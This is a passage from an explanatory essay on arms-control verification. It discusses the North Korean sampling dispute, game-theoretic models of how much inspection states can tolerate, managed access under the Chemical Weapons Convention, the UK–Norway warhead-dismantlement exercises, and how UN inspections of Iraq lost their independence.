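No protocol has followed. Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018), in *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, use the convention as their example of an agreement that may not lend itself to verification and will inevitably be violated, but might still be valuable for setting a norm. In 2022 the members set up a working group with compliance and verification on its agenda, hoping it would finish before the end of 2025, but by the close of its August 2025 session it had not agreed on a verification mechanism. In September 2025 Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that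 his government would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system. Such a system might find suspicious patterns that people miss, but the members would still have to agree on what distinguishes a vaccine program from a weapons program.

### North Korea in 2008

Inspectors had a good chance of measuring the disputed quantity of plutonium in North Korea, but the parties argued over whether they had agreed to allow the measurements.

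In September 2005 the two Koreas, China, Japan, Russia and the United States adopted a joint statement whose goal was "the verifiable denuclearization of the Korean Peninsula". North Korea undertook to abandon its nuclear weapons and existing nuclear programs, and Washington mostly understood denuclearization to mean that. But the phrase covers the whole peninsula. 38 North's *Lessons from the Unhappy History of Verification in North Korea* (2018) recounts that in August 2008 a North Korean spokesman insisted that denuclearization also required checks that no nuclear weapons had returned "in and around South Korea". The United States had affirmed in 2005 that it had no nuclear weapons on the peninsula, but it had not offered to let anyone check. The word "around" might also include American submarines and bombers.

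A second agreement, in October 2007, was more specific. North Korea would disable its plutonium facilities at Yongbyon and provide "a complete and correct declaration" of its nuclear programs. In return it would get fuel oil, and the United States would begin removing it from the list of state sponsors of terrorism. The agreement contained no provision for verifying the declaration because the parties had left verification to a later phase.

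North Korea delivered the declaration on June 26, 2008. Kim (2010), in *The Torturous Dilemma*, reports that it listed about 38 kilograms of plutonium. American estimates ran as high as 50 kilograms. The formal declaration did not cover uranium enrichment or nuclear help to Syria. Christopher Hill, the chief US negotiator, had suggested a separate confidential document in which North Korea would "acknowledge" American concerns about both without admitting anything.

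Sampling was the obvious way to test the plutonium figure, because traces on equipment and in waste can show how often a plant has separated plutonium. North Korea had reason to know this from 1992, when it told the International Atomic Energy Agency that it had separated plutonium once, in 1990, and the agency's samples then pointed to three occasions. But the samples did not establish how much plutonium North Korea had extracted, and the quantity was still in dispute 16 years later.

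The United States now asked for a verification protocol before it would complete its side of the 2007 bargain. Its draft, reproduced in the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Global Fissile Material Report 2009* (2009), would have let experts enter any site on request, declared or not, and take samples out of North Korea. Condoleezza Rice, the secretary of state, acknowledged in June that Washington was moving verification up from the third phase to the second. On August 11 President Bush could have taken North Korea off the terrorism list but did not. North Korea stopped disabling Yongbyon within days and later shut inspectors out.

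Hill went to Pyongyang at the start of October. On October 11 the United States took North Korea off the list and announced an agreement. The U.S. State Department's *U.S.-North Korea Understandings on Verification* (2008) listed "sampling and forensic activities" among the agreed measures and described the agreement as a joint document and "certain other understandings". At the U.S. State Department's *Briefing on North Korea* (2008) the same day, the spokesman told reporters that the package included every element of verification Washington had sought, though one of his colleagues conceded that it wasn't yet "tied up in a pretty bow".

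In mid-November North Korea denied that it had agreed to sampling. The accounts then stood as follows.

| | American draft, 2008 | October deal, by the American account | October deal, by the North Korean account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites not declared | Full access on request | Access by mutual consent | No mention in the November statement |
| Samples | Experts may collect them and take them abroad | Sampling agreed | No sampling, only visits, documents and interviews |
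| Form | Written proposal | Joint document plus oral understandings | Only the written terms bind |

Both governments may have described the same meeting accurately. Crail, in *North Korea Hedges on Nuclear Sampling*, pointed out that North Korea's denial addressed only the written accord and did not rule out an oral promise. Kim reports that American officials later admitted that most of the agreement had been oral.

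The six governments met in Beijing from December 8 to 11 to put the terms in writing. According to the Arms Control Association's *Six-Party Talks Stall Over Sampling*, China's drafts avoided the word "sampling" and used phrases such as "scientific verification procedures". Hill reported that most delegations were prepared to work with the Chinese text but North Korea was not. North Korea compared the demand for samples to a house search. The six-party talks never resumed. North Korea left them in April 2009 and tested a second nuclear device the next month.

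Analysts disagree about whether better drafting would have prevented this. 38 North mainly blames the United States and its allies for adding a demand that was not in the 2007 agreement, which prompted North Korea to retaliate. Koch and colleagues argue that the regime was never willing to make its weapons program transparent, whatever it was offered. Gary Samore, a former US official, thought in November 2008 that it would allow sampling "if the price is right".

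The December meeting suggests that bad drafting was not the only problem, since a government willing to allow samples but embarrassed by the word could have accepted the Chinese text. But the missing terms did real damage. The 2007 agreement had no terms on verification, which gave North Korea a fair complaint in August. And because the October promise was oral, Washington took North Korea off the list, a step Pyongyang had badly wanted, before learning that Pyongyang would not put sampling in writing.

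### When vagueness can be repaired

If parties had to settle every term before they started, some would never start. Mayhew and colleagues describe "constructive ambiguity", the use of vague wording so that parties with incompatible positions can agree on a text and read it differently. They call it risky, but think it can work very well when the parties badly want an agreement and the unclear point is a side issue.

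The 2007 agreement with North Korea shows that vague terms can make progress possible. By the end of 2008 North Korea had completed eight of the 11 steps for disabling Yongbyon, unloaded about 5,000 of 8,000 spent fuel rods and handed over some 18,000 pages of operating records. If the Americans had insisted on a sampling clause in 2007, they might have got none of this. But disablement was meant only to keep the plants out of use for at least a year, so most of the gain was temporary. The wording on enrichment only postponed the problem, and in 2010 North Korea showed the American scientist Siegfried Hecker a plant with 2,000 centrifuges.

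Governments sometimes agree on the meaning of a vague term after signing a treaty. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 forbade the United States and the Soviet Union to test air-defense equipment "in an ABM mode", meaning against long-range missiles, but did not define the phrase. In 1978 the two governments agreed on what counted as such a test, using a standing commission that the treaty had set up. Neither had built its defenses around a particular reading, and both wanted to keep the treaty.

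A commission helps less when the parties disagree about facts, or when one of them no longer wants the bargain. Mayhew and colleagues blame the INF Treaty's collapse in 2019 in no small part on the parties' failure to make full use of its commission, and warn that compliance disputes become harder to resolve once they are public. They may expect too much of the commission, since both governments knew what the range limit was, but Russia denied that its cruise missile exceeded it.

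Parties therefore seem able to clarify a vague term when the term is not itself what they are bargaining over and both would lose by leaving it unclear. The meaning of a radar test met both conditions, but sampling met neither, because the size of North Korea's plutonium stock was close to the center of the dispute and North Korea could gain by keeping it uncertain. The Biological Weapons Convention fails the first condition, because its ban depends entirely on the difference between a peaceful and a hostile purpose.

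A and B don't need all 124 definitions on the day they sign, but they need each one before the first step that relies on it. They must define "missile" before B draws up its list, and agree on inspectors' powers before the first visit. Similarly, an AI company that promises outside assessors "employee-like access" needs to define the phrase before an assessor asks for something the company would rather not show.

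A and B should agree early on what counts as a breach, even though nobody needs the standard until something goes wrong. Before the first discrepancy, neither knows whether a strict rule will help or hurt it, so each has some reason to accept a fair one. Once the commission has found the missile with its engine intact, B will want a lenient rule, A will want a strict one, and each will suspect the other's reasons.

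## Tolerable access: when inspection reveals too much

A party to an agreement may expect inspections to harm it by revealing more than whether it has complied. An inspector who enters a state's depot to count missiles also sees how thick the doors are and when the guards change. These details don't show whether the state has kept its promise, but they would help the other party attack the depot.

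Government A may refuse an inspection to protect legitimate secrets or to hide a breach, and government B can't easily tell which. Suppose B thinks A is as likely to be cheating as not, and that every cheat would refuse. If four in five honest governments would also refuse, A's refusal should raise B's estimate of cheating only from 50 to 56 percent. If only one in ten would, the estimate should rise to 91 percent. A refusal is therefore good evidence of cheating only when the inspection would reveal little that an honest government wants to keep secret.

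### Iraq's refusals

Iraq obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors in the 1990s, and senior American officials concluded that it had weapons to hide. But Iraq had suspended its weapons programs by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) draws on research by Gregory Koblentz to argue that Saddam Hussein was mainly protecting himself. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams.

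Nearly all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to places connected with the regime's security, such as the presidential palaces. The palaces were big enough to hide a weapons program, so inspectors had good reason to search them, but Saddam also lived in them. The Special Security Office likewise both concealed weapons work and guarded Saddam. In captured recordings, he and his officials discussed whether giving in to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

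Iraq had hidden most of its biological weapons program from foreign inspectors for years after the Gulf War, until Saddam's son-in-law defected. But the recordings are better evidence of motive than most governments leave behind, because people speaking in a private meeting had little reason to invent excuses meant for inspectors.

### How much access cost an agreement can bear

In the earlier illustration, A gained 4 if B complied, lost 10 if B cheated undetected and lost 2 if the inspectors caught B. If A thinks compliance is 60 percent likely and the inspectors catch four breaches in five (d = 0.8), the agreement is worth 0.96 to A before access cost. Any access cost above 0.96 makes the agreement a net loss for A. A can't avoid this loss by dropping inspections, because the agreement is then worth −1.6.

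Inspections harm A here because it has to open its own bases too, and the harm probably grows as inspections become more thorough. Suppose A and B can choose among three kinds of inspection, and each kind does twice as much harm to A if it has many secrets at its bases as it does if A has few.

| What inspectors may do | d | Worth to A before access cost | Worth with few secrets (access cost) | Worth with many secrets (access cost) |
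|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count missiles at the gates | 0.6 | 0.32 | 0.12 (0.2) | −0.08 (0.4) |
| Enter the depots | 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.36 (0.6) | −0.24 (1.2) |
| Enter every building | 1 | 1.60 | −0.80 (2.4) | −3.20 (4.8) |

If A has few secrets, it does best with depot visits and should refuse the inspections that would catch every breach. If it has many secrets, it should refuse all three, even though it trusts B as much as before.

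### Coe and Vaynman's model

Coe and Vaynman think that fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation, doesn't fully explain why arms control is rare, because a state can prove its compliance by letting the other side inspect it. They built a model to explain why states often refuse such inspections.

In the basic version, state A does the monitoring and only state B might arm. They bargain over some dispute, round after round.

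1. A either takes a costly action against B, such as an attack or its own arms buildup, or offers B a share of what they are disputing.
2. B opens itself to monitoring or stays closed, and accepts or rejects the offer.
3. If B accepts, it decides whether to spend k on arming. The attempt succeeds with probability λ, and A learns of a success at once.
4. If the attempt fails, A still detects it with probability τ, which is higher when B is open.

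Without an agreement, B stays closed and tries to arm, because an armed B can demand better terms. A puts up with this, arms in response or attacks. To avoid the expense, A can offer B more generous terms for not arming and withdraw them if it discovers an attempt. B will keep that bargain if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k.

S is what the two states save by avoiding arms and conflict, so it is the most A can offer as a reward. The expression in square brackets is the chance that B's attempt is detected. W is what B can expect once it has armed, and V is what it gets if A punishes it. The discount factor δ is slightly below 1 because these consequences arrive a round later. B therefore complies when the reward it risks losing is at least as large as its expected gain from arming, minus the cost.

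Suppose, for illustration, that λ is 0.1, S is 2, W − V is 12 and k is 0.2, and ignore the small effect of discounting. Then τ must be at least 0.44. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. If A's satellites and spies can meet it alone, the parties don't need inspectors.

There is also a maximum to how much inspection can reveal, called the security requirement. The more A learns about B, the better A would do in a war or an arms race, and the more tempted it is to use the knowledge. A more favorable agreement could dissuade A, but it would leave B with less, and B can always shut the inspectors out and arm openly. An agreement is therefore possible only if A's payoff from exploiting what it has learned and B's payoff from shutting inspectors out and arming add up to no more than the total to be divided.

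If A's temptation becomes too strong once τ passes 0.6, the parties can agree on any level of inspection from 0.44 to 0.6. If it becomes too strong once τ passes 0.4, they cannot agree, because any level safe enough for B reveals too little for A.

Coe and Vaynman conclude from this that if inspectors could learn nothing except whether B was arming, some agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. Suppose B could build a decisive weapon in a month and A would need a year to respond. With perfect monitoring, if B broke the agreement, A would face a rival that had just started to arm, just as it would have with no agreement.

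Coe and Vaynman applied the same reasoning to the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, which provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Critics considered this omission a weakness. Coe and Vaynman answered that access to the bases could have given the United States targets for a future attack, so a stricter agreement might have been too dangerous for Iran to accept.

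The model assumes that inspections cost no money and never produce a false alarm, and that B either arms or doesn't. Coe and Vaynman expect that relaxing these assumptions would change little, and an appendix extends the results to two states that can both arm. A more problematic assumption is that each state knows everything relevant except whether B has tried to arm. Coe and Vaynman themselves say that Washington was largely unaware of how much inspections in Iraq threatened Saddam. American ignorance of that threat may therefore have contributed to the war as much as the threat itself, but the model leaves out this possibility.

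### The historical evidence

Coe and Vaynman tested the model on Iraq, the interwar years and the Cold War. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited large warships without any inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident it would soon hear of any new one. Armies and air forces were harder to watch, because a country could quickly turn conscripts into soldiers and airliner factories into bomber factories. Limiting them would have required inspectors, and the governments never agreed on any limits.

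Inspection was feasible, since the Allies had already supervised German disarmament and thought it had worked. Britain objected that inspectors would reveal how dangerously low its stocks of war material had run, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called "the bareness of the cupboard". Britain had promised in the Locarno treaty to help defend France, and ministers worried that the French would stop believing the promise if they saw the stocks. Inspection can therefore harm a state by revealing its weakness to allies, as well as by revealing targets to enemies.

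During the Cold War talks on the INF Treaty, inspection became less threatening to both sides. In the first round, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections at any time and place, which it later judged too risky for its own secrets. In the second round it proposed access to a single production plant, with a sensor that would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the details of other missiles. Soviet leaders also came to believe that their generals were resisting inspection mostly to hide waste and incompetence, which would be embarrassing but wouldn't alter the balance of power.

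The Soviet change of mind supports the theory but makes it harder to test. How tolerable access is depends partly on what leaders believe, and a leader who wants a treaty may persuade himself that the risks are small. Gorbachev's wish for an agreement could explain both why the Soviets reassessed the risks and why he signed.

According to Coe and Vaynman, the arms races in their three settings account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure covers everything the states spent in those settings, whatever the reason, so it doesn't measure how much arming happened because inspection would have revealed too much.

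In his foreword to Dodge's paper for the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), Keith Payne offers a rival explanation close to Gray's paradox. He argues that hostile opponents won't limit the capabilities they consider critical to their political goals. In the model, B gives up arming because A grants by negotiation what B would have won with weapons. If B wants something A would never grant, such as the conquest of A's ally, Payne's explanation seems better, and no inspection method would help.

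Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, accepts that espionage is a legitimate concern but starts by asking why adversaries negotiate at all. His approach fits the present stalemate well, since Washington, Moscow and Beijing haven't got as far as discussing inspections.

### Dual-use technology

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) criticized earlier work, including Vaynman's own with Coe, for treating dual use as something a technology either has or lacks. Almost every military technology has civilian uses, so they sorted technologies by two other properties. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, and it determines how closely inspectors must look. Integration is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology, and it determines how much else inspectors are likely to see.

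| | Easy to distinguish | Hard to distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| Few uses | Long-range missiles since about 1970: agreed limits | Production of nuclear material: agreed limits with intrusive inspections |
| Many uses | Warships and combat aircraft: agreed limits with few or no inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and modern spacecraft: almost no agreed limits |

A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors have to go inside. Countries can tolerate this because nuclear plants are separate from most of their other military activity, and inspectors there learn little about the army or air force. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets from their nuclear plants, but they also saw an advantage in showing Moscow that they weren't building a bomb.

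Technologies that are hard to distinguish and widely used fall into what Vaynman and Volpe call a "dead zone". Anti-satellite weapons are their main example. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and by the 1970s satellites served both conventional forces and civilian businesses. The superpowers held three rounds of talks on these weapons between 1978 and 1989. Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned systems, and the Americans couldn't find a way to prove it was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban would be impossible to verify and that disclosing information through inspections could create "an unacceptable risk".

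Vaynman and Volpe also qualified Coe and Vaynman's account of the missile talks. A proposed freeze on missiles failed in 1964, but the superpowers agreed on limits in 1972, and Coe and Vaynman attributed the difference to better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe found that the way the Soviet Union deployed its missiles had changed too. In the early 1960s it used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and spacecraft. By the early 1970s it kept its missiles in underground silos and launched spacecraft from well-known surface sites, so American analysts could tell them apart.

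The data cover 24 technologies in 29 episodes, since some technologies changed category over time. Only two episodes involve technologies that are both easy to distinguish and little used, and only five fall in the dead zone, so the results for those categories rest on few cases. It is also unclear how much anyone wanted to limit some of the technologies, such as motor vehicles. Anti-satellite weapons are better evidence because the governments repeatedly tried to limit them.

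Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the dead zone and predict that efforts to control military AI will face "insurmountable challenges". Military and civilian systems will probably look alike from outside, and inspectors who studied their inner workings could learn about many other weapons and products. Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting how states use such technologies rather than whether they possess them, though violations would then be visible only after the damage was done. Their prediction assumes that inspectors have to see the inner workings, which may not be true if inspectors can check AI computation while its contents stay private.

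### Managed access under the Chemical Weapons Convention

Managed access means inspection under agreed limits that protect secrets unrelated to compliance. In the illustration, an A with many secrets refused depot visits because its loss from access was 1.2. If A may cover its other equipment before the inspectors enter, that loss falls to 0.5, but breaches also become easier to hide, so d falls from 0.8 to 0.75. The agreement's value to A rises from −0.24 to 0.3, so access becomes tolerable and A can sign.

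The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has detailed rules for limiting what inspectors learn. The chemical industry had pressed the negotiators for inspections that would protect its trade secrets. Any member can request a "challenge" inspection, a right that the Center for Nonproliferation Studies described as a key element of the treaty's verification system. The treaty's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* lets the inspected state remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. The state may also limit sample analysis to checking for listed chemicals, and ask inspectors to choose a set number of buildings instead of entering them all. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it has covered or closed off has nothing to do with the suspected breach, for example by partly lifting a cover.

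These rules probably made the treaty easier to accept, but they have not been tested in a real dispute. By 2021, 24 years after the treaty took effect, no member had requested a challenge inspection.

### The UK–Norway exercises

Britain and Norway tried managed access on the harder problem of how inspectors from a country without nuclear weapons could confirm that another country had dismantled a warhead. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear states to help others build weapons, and inspectors who learned how a warhead works would endanger every country, not only the host.

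The participants included Britain's defense ministry, its Atomic Weapons Establishment and four Norwegian research bodies. The Verification Research, Training and Information Centre (VERTIC), a non-governmental organization, observed. *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (Norway and United Kingdom, 2010) describes this as the first such collaboration between a state with nuclear weapons and one without.

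The first two exercises, a preparatory visit in December 2008 and a full inspection in June 2009, took place in Norway. Norway and Britain swapped roles to reduce the risk of leaking real secrets. The Norwegians played "Torland", a nuclear state dismantling a bomb called Odin, and the British played inspectors from "Luvania". Radioactive cobalt stood in for plutonium.

The Norwegian hosts took away phones and watches, searched the inspectors with a metal detector, and gave them numbered notepads, which the hosts collected and read at the end of each visit. They covered sensitive objects and supplied all the equipment the inspectors used in the secure area. The inspectors sealed containers and rooms with tags that held glitter in a random pattern, then compared photographs to see whether anyone had replaced a seal.

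The exercise also tested an information barrier, a device that gives a yes-or-no result without showing the measurement. The device combined a radiation detector with a small electronic unit. A green light came on if the radiation from a closed container matched the declared material, and a red light came on if it didn't. The unit then deleted the data. The inspectors used the device successfully four times.

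Some seals also peeled off the painted walls, and vehicles proved almost impossible to seal properly. The inspectors couldn't seal the covered tools that the hosts needed for the dismantling, and these might have hidden stolen material. At times the inspectors outnumbered the hosts and could take measurements unsupervised. Both teams still reported high confidence that they had met their obligations.

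The inspectors had no way to establish that the object was an Odin bomb to begin with, which specialists call the initialization problem. They could follow a container throughout and know that it held radioactive material, but a determined host could have put the same material in a dummy. Serial numbers and an edited history of the weapon helped a little, but the host had supplied those too.

In the third exercise, held in December 2010 at the Atomic Weapons Establishment in Britain, the British hosted and the Norwegians inspected. The organizers told the hosts to put security first and to respond only to requests. Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) reports that this exercise went much less well. The hosts withheld the building plans and wouldn't discuss how they had built the warhead containers. The inspectors couldn't work out where someone might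 remove material, or whether the host could fake a radiation reading. They left without a clear idea of how the building fitted into the dismantling process.

The 2010 visit was preparatory, so its results aren't directly comparable with those of 2009, but the contrast suggests that the inspectors' confidence depended heavily on how helpful the host was. Norway and Britain are also allies, and neither feared that the other would use the visit to plan an attack. The exercises therefore show that hosts can admit foreigners to a weapons site without giving away its secrets, but they are weak evidence of how rivals would behave there.

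### Whether to believe the green light

Both sides must still trust the information barrier itself. The host needs to know that the device doesn't secretly store or transmit the measurement, and the inspectors need to know that nobody has rigged it to show a pass. Each side wants to be the last to handle the device, because whoever has it alone might alter it.

Norway and the United Kingdom tried to solve this by jointly designing the barrier from ordinary commercial parts that either side could check. An inspector could ask the host to swap a component and then examine the one removed. But once the device had been used, inspectors could no longer do this with the unit that processed the data. In the 2009 exercise, the inspectors also didn't authenticate the equipment they received from the host.

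After the exercises, the partners adapted the barrier to test whether plutonium was weapons-grade, using the ratio of two plutonium isotopes. They tried it on real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012 and on standard samples in 2014. They also wrote two versions of the software to see which was easier to check for tampering. By 2015 the barrier worked in a laboratory, but Norway and the United Kingdom still described it as a research tool and expected difficulties using it at a real site.

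They also warned against confusing trust with confidence. Trust, in the definition they took from King's College London, is a positive expectation about another party's intentions, while confidence is a judgment from evidence. The hosts and inspectors grew friendlier as the 2009 exercise went on, which made the work easier but could have led the inspectors to mistake liking their hosts for having checked them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* reports that an American and British exercise in 2010 and 2011 showed confidence was also easily disrupted.

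A jointly built device is still easier for the parties to accept than letting rival inspectors see a warhead. Engineers from both sides can take apart its circuit boards to look for a hidden memory chip, while an inspector who has seen a warhead's design can't be made to forget it. But the device can only check what the host has declared. If a government won't state how much plutonium a warhead contains, the device can't test the amount, and the decision to state it belongs to the government rather than to engineers.

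## The verifier and the judgement: who inspects, who decides and who responds

Once A and B have agreed on what they promised and how much inspectors may see, they still have to decide who will inspect, who will rule on the findings, and how to respond to a breach. A scheme that gets one of these right can still fail because of another.

### Three separate conditions

A party accepts a verifier when it lets that verifier in and is prepared to hear unwelcome findings. A verifier is independent when no party can control what it finds or reports. A body has authority when it has the right to decide whether the findings amount to a breach, and the means to respond.

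Suppose the commission checking A and B consists of retired generals from A's closest ally. B might accept the commission because B badly needs the treaty, but the commission isn't independent. A Swiss commission might be independent, but B could refuse to admit it. Now suppose both states admit the Swiss commission, and it reports that B has hidden six missiles. If the treaty doesn't specify who rules on such a report, A and B will argue about it much as they would have about a satellite photograph. Some verifiers work without such an authority, as the Northern Ireland disarmament commission did, but then the parties have to respond to the findings themselves.

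Acceptance depends on the parties' attitudes and can vanish overnight. Independence is easier for an outsider to check, by asking five questions.

1. Who appoints the head of the verifier, and can one party dismiss them? If A can block a second term, the head has a reason to go easy on A near the end of the first.
2. Who pays? A state that provides a quarter of the budget can threaten to withhold it.
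3. Whom do the staff work for? An inspector on loan from A's defense ministry will go back to a career there.
4. Who picks the sites? A commission without satellites of its own will tend to look wherever its informants point.
5. To whom may the verifier report, and can a party stop or edit the report?

An auditor that the audited company picks and pays starts at a disadvantage on these tests. But the inspected party may be less willing to accept a more independent verifier. The IAEA, for example, lets a state reject particular inspectors for any reason. This gives the agency less control over its staffing, but probably makes governments more willing to admit the other inspectors.

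### International or national verifiers

A and B could also rely on their own satellites instead of a commission. Krass weighed the alternatives in *Technology and politics*, the fourth chapter of his SIPRI book. His main argument for international bodies was that most states have no satellites and must take the word of those that do.

In September 1979 an American Vela satellite, designed to detect nuclear explosions, recorded a flash in the far south that might have been a South African test. A panel convened by the president's science adviser concluded that the flash was probably not a nuclear explosion, but a group at the US Naval Research Laboratory concluded that it was. The US government kept the data secret, so Angola and Mozambique, which had the most reason to worry, could check neither conclusion. American analysts were accusing each other of political motives, and Krass doubted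 that other governments would be less suspicious.

In 1984, Iran asked the UN secretary-general to investigate chemical attacks in its war with Iraq. Iran let international experts visit the sites and take samples, and they reported unequivocally that two types of chemical weapon had been used, though they did not name the attacker. An earlier UN team investigating "yellow rain", an alleged toxic weapon in Southeast Asia, never reached the sites and came to no firm conclusion. The two teams had similar authority, so the host's cooperation probably explains much of the difference.

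Krass also argued against international bodies. On paper, the IAEA's inspectors could go to all relevant places at all times, but in practice they needed a state's permission for anything beyond a routine visit. The agency could punish a refusal only by reporting it, cutting off technical help and suspending the state's membership. Governments had accepted even this much largely because the United States offered them nuclear technology in return. No single supplier of chemical or biological technology could have made a similar offer.

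Krass also objected that fact-finding is never free of politics. The Swedish diplomat Alva Myrdal had proposed an international organization that would collect and pass on data about disarmament but never give a verdict. Krass replied that a satellite can't photograph the whole Earth in detail, so someone has to choose where to point it. Handing out raw images would favor states with experts to read them, while handing out interpretations would start disputes about the interpreters.

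Most of these difficulties apply to national monitoring as well. The CIA also chooses where to point its satellites, and fewer people can question its choices. The advantage of national monitoring is that the government that finds the breach usually cares about it and can act.

### "After Detection—What?"

Fred Iklé, a RAND Corporation analyst who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought that the debate over detection had neglected what happens after a violation is detected. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, Iklé (1960) argued that the risk of detection deters only violators who expect the consequences to outweigh the gains. He brought the issue to a wider public in "After Detection—What?", published in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1961.

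Roberts (2001) explains in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* that Iklé divided military responses into two kinds. A restorative response puts the injured state back where it would have been without the agreement, while a punitive response also leaves the violator worse off. Restorative responses deter poorly, because a violator that gets caught is no worse off than before and one that doesn't get caught comes out ahead.

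In the earlier illustration, B gained 2 by complying and 5 by cheating undetected. To deter cheating, the chance of detection, d, had to be above 0.6 if the response was restorative, but only above 0.3 if it was punitive and B lost 5.

Those figures assumed that a response was certain. Suppose instead that A punishes a detected breach with probability r, and otherwise does nothing and lets B keep its 5. B's expected payoff from cheating is then

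5(1 − d) + d[5(1 − r) − 5r] = 5 − 10dr.

B does better by complying when d × r is above 0.3, where d is the chance that inspectors catch a breach and r is the chance that A responds to it. If A is certain to respond, inspectors who catch a third of breaches are enough. If A responds half the time, they have to catch more than 60 percent. If A responds only a quarter of the time, B will cheat even when it is certain to be caught, and money spent on better inspectors is wasted.

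Iklé had several reasons to expect a low r. The injured government may not want to put its other policies at risk over a breach it can no longer prevent. World opinion against a violator fades quickly. Economic and political sanctions deter cautious governments more than adventurous ones. Punishing B would also require A to spend more on defense and risk an arms race, and B may doubt that A will do it.

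Roberts added that the problem changes when many states sign a treaty, because a breach usually threatens only a few of them. He observed that Middle Eastern members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) showed little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian members little interest in Iraq's. By 2001 many American allies also doubted American evidence. The United States had failed to convince them about yellow rain, or about a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan that it bombed in 1998. Roberts suspected that some of them found it easier to dispute the evidence than to act on it. If so, an independent verifier can raise r a little by removing that excuse, but it can't give a distant government a reason to care about the breach.

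### Iraq: inspection without free consent

Few verifiers have had as much authority behind them as the inspectors who went to Iraq in 1991. Iraq had just lost the Gulf War, and Security Council resolution 687, adopted that April, required it to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its nuclear weapons program and any missile with a range over 150 kilometers. The Council created the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) to oversee most of this and left the nuclear part to the IAEA. Iraq could not freely export oil until it had complied. It had little choice but to accept the terms, and did so in writing within days.

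UNSCOM supervised the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions and about 690 tonnes of chemical agent, and in 1996 it demolished the main biological weapons plant. It eventually accounted for 817 of the 819 long-range missiles that Iraq had imported from the Soviet Union.

Iraq had also secretly destroyed many weapons, along with records of them, in the summer of 1991. This was itself a breach, because Resolution 687 required international supervision, and it made an honest account nearly impossible later. Similarly, if B secretly blew up 30 undeclared missiles, then years later admitted they had existed and said they were gone, the commission might find 24 engines but could not tell whether the other six missiles had been destroyed or hidden.

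#### How UNSCOM lost its independence

In 1999 the Council replaced UNSCOM with the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). The five tests show what the Council tried to correct.

| Test | UNSCOM | UNMOVIC |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | The UN secretary-general chose the chairman | The secretary-general chose the chairman, with the Council's approval |
| Funding | Governments and frozen Iraqi assets at first, Iraqi oil revenue later | Iraqi oil revenue |
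| Staffing | Mostly experts on loan from governments | UN employees |
| Choice of sites | The chairman, relying heavily on American intelligence | The chairman, with tips from several governments |
| Right to report | Directly to the Security Council | Directly to the Security Council |

UNSCOM did well on appointment and reporting, but it relied on governments for intelligence. Iraqi guards moved documents and equipment out of buildings shortly before inspectors arrived, and UNSCOM had no spies or satellites to find out where the material went. The United States lent it a U-2 reconnaissance aircraft. From 1996 some inspectors carried radio scanners to overhear the guards, and friendly governments helped decode the recordings.

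The same guards protected Saddam Hussein, so the recordings were just as useful to anyone planning to overthrow him. Early in 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the operation for its own purposes. According to the *Washington Post*, American agents had also hidden listening equipment in UNSCOM's remote monitoring system without telling UNSCOM. Iraq had complained for years that the inspectors were spies, and some of them had in effect been spying, knowingly or not.

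In December 1998 UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, reported that Iraq was not cooperating. The inspectors left just before the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days, and Iraq kept them out for almost four years. Koch and colleagues judge the bombing counterproductive, though they generally favor firm responses.

#### From findings to war

In November 2002 the Council unanimously passed resolution 1441, which gave Iraq a "final opportunity" to comply and threatened "serious consequences". Inspectors returned within three weeks, while American troops were gathering in the Gulf. By mid-March UNMOVIC had made more than 700 inspections at some 400 sites. It found no chemical or biological arsenal, but it did find missiles that exceeded the permitted range, which Iraq began to destroy. UNMOVIC's chairman, Hans Blix, said that the remaining work would take months. Mohamed ElBaradei,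 who headed the IAEA, reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons program.

Koch and colleagues point out that Butler stressed noncompliance, as Blix did to a lesser degree, while ElBaradei stressed compliance, but they can't tell whether the three verifiers had different standards or Iraq had been more open about its nuclear work. Either way, governments that wanted a war and governments that opposed one could both find support in the reports.

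Resolution 1441 also left open who would decide whether Iraq had failed to comply. The United States and Britain argued that existing resolutions allowed them to use force, while France, Russia and Germany wanted the Council to decide again. The United States and Britain invaded on March 20, 2003. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that then searched the country, found old chemical shells but no stockpiles. In 2004 it concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear program and destroyed its chemical stocks in 1991.

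The inspections had therefore mostly succeeded in disarming Iraq, although the inspectors couldn't prove it. They could say certain weapons were unaccounted for, and governments inclined to war took this to mean Iraq still had them. A gap in the accounts was weak evidence of hidden weapons, since secret destruction explained it equally well.

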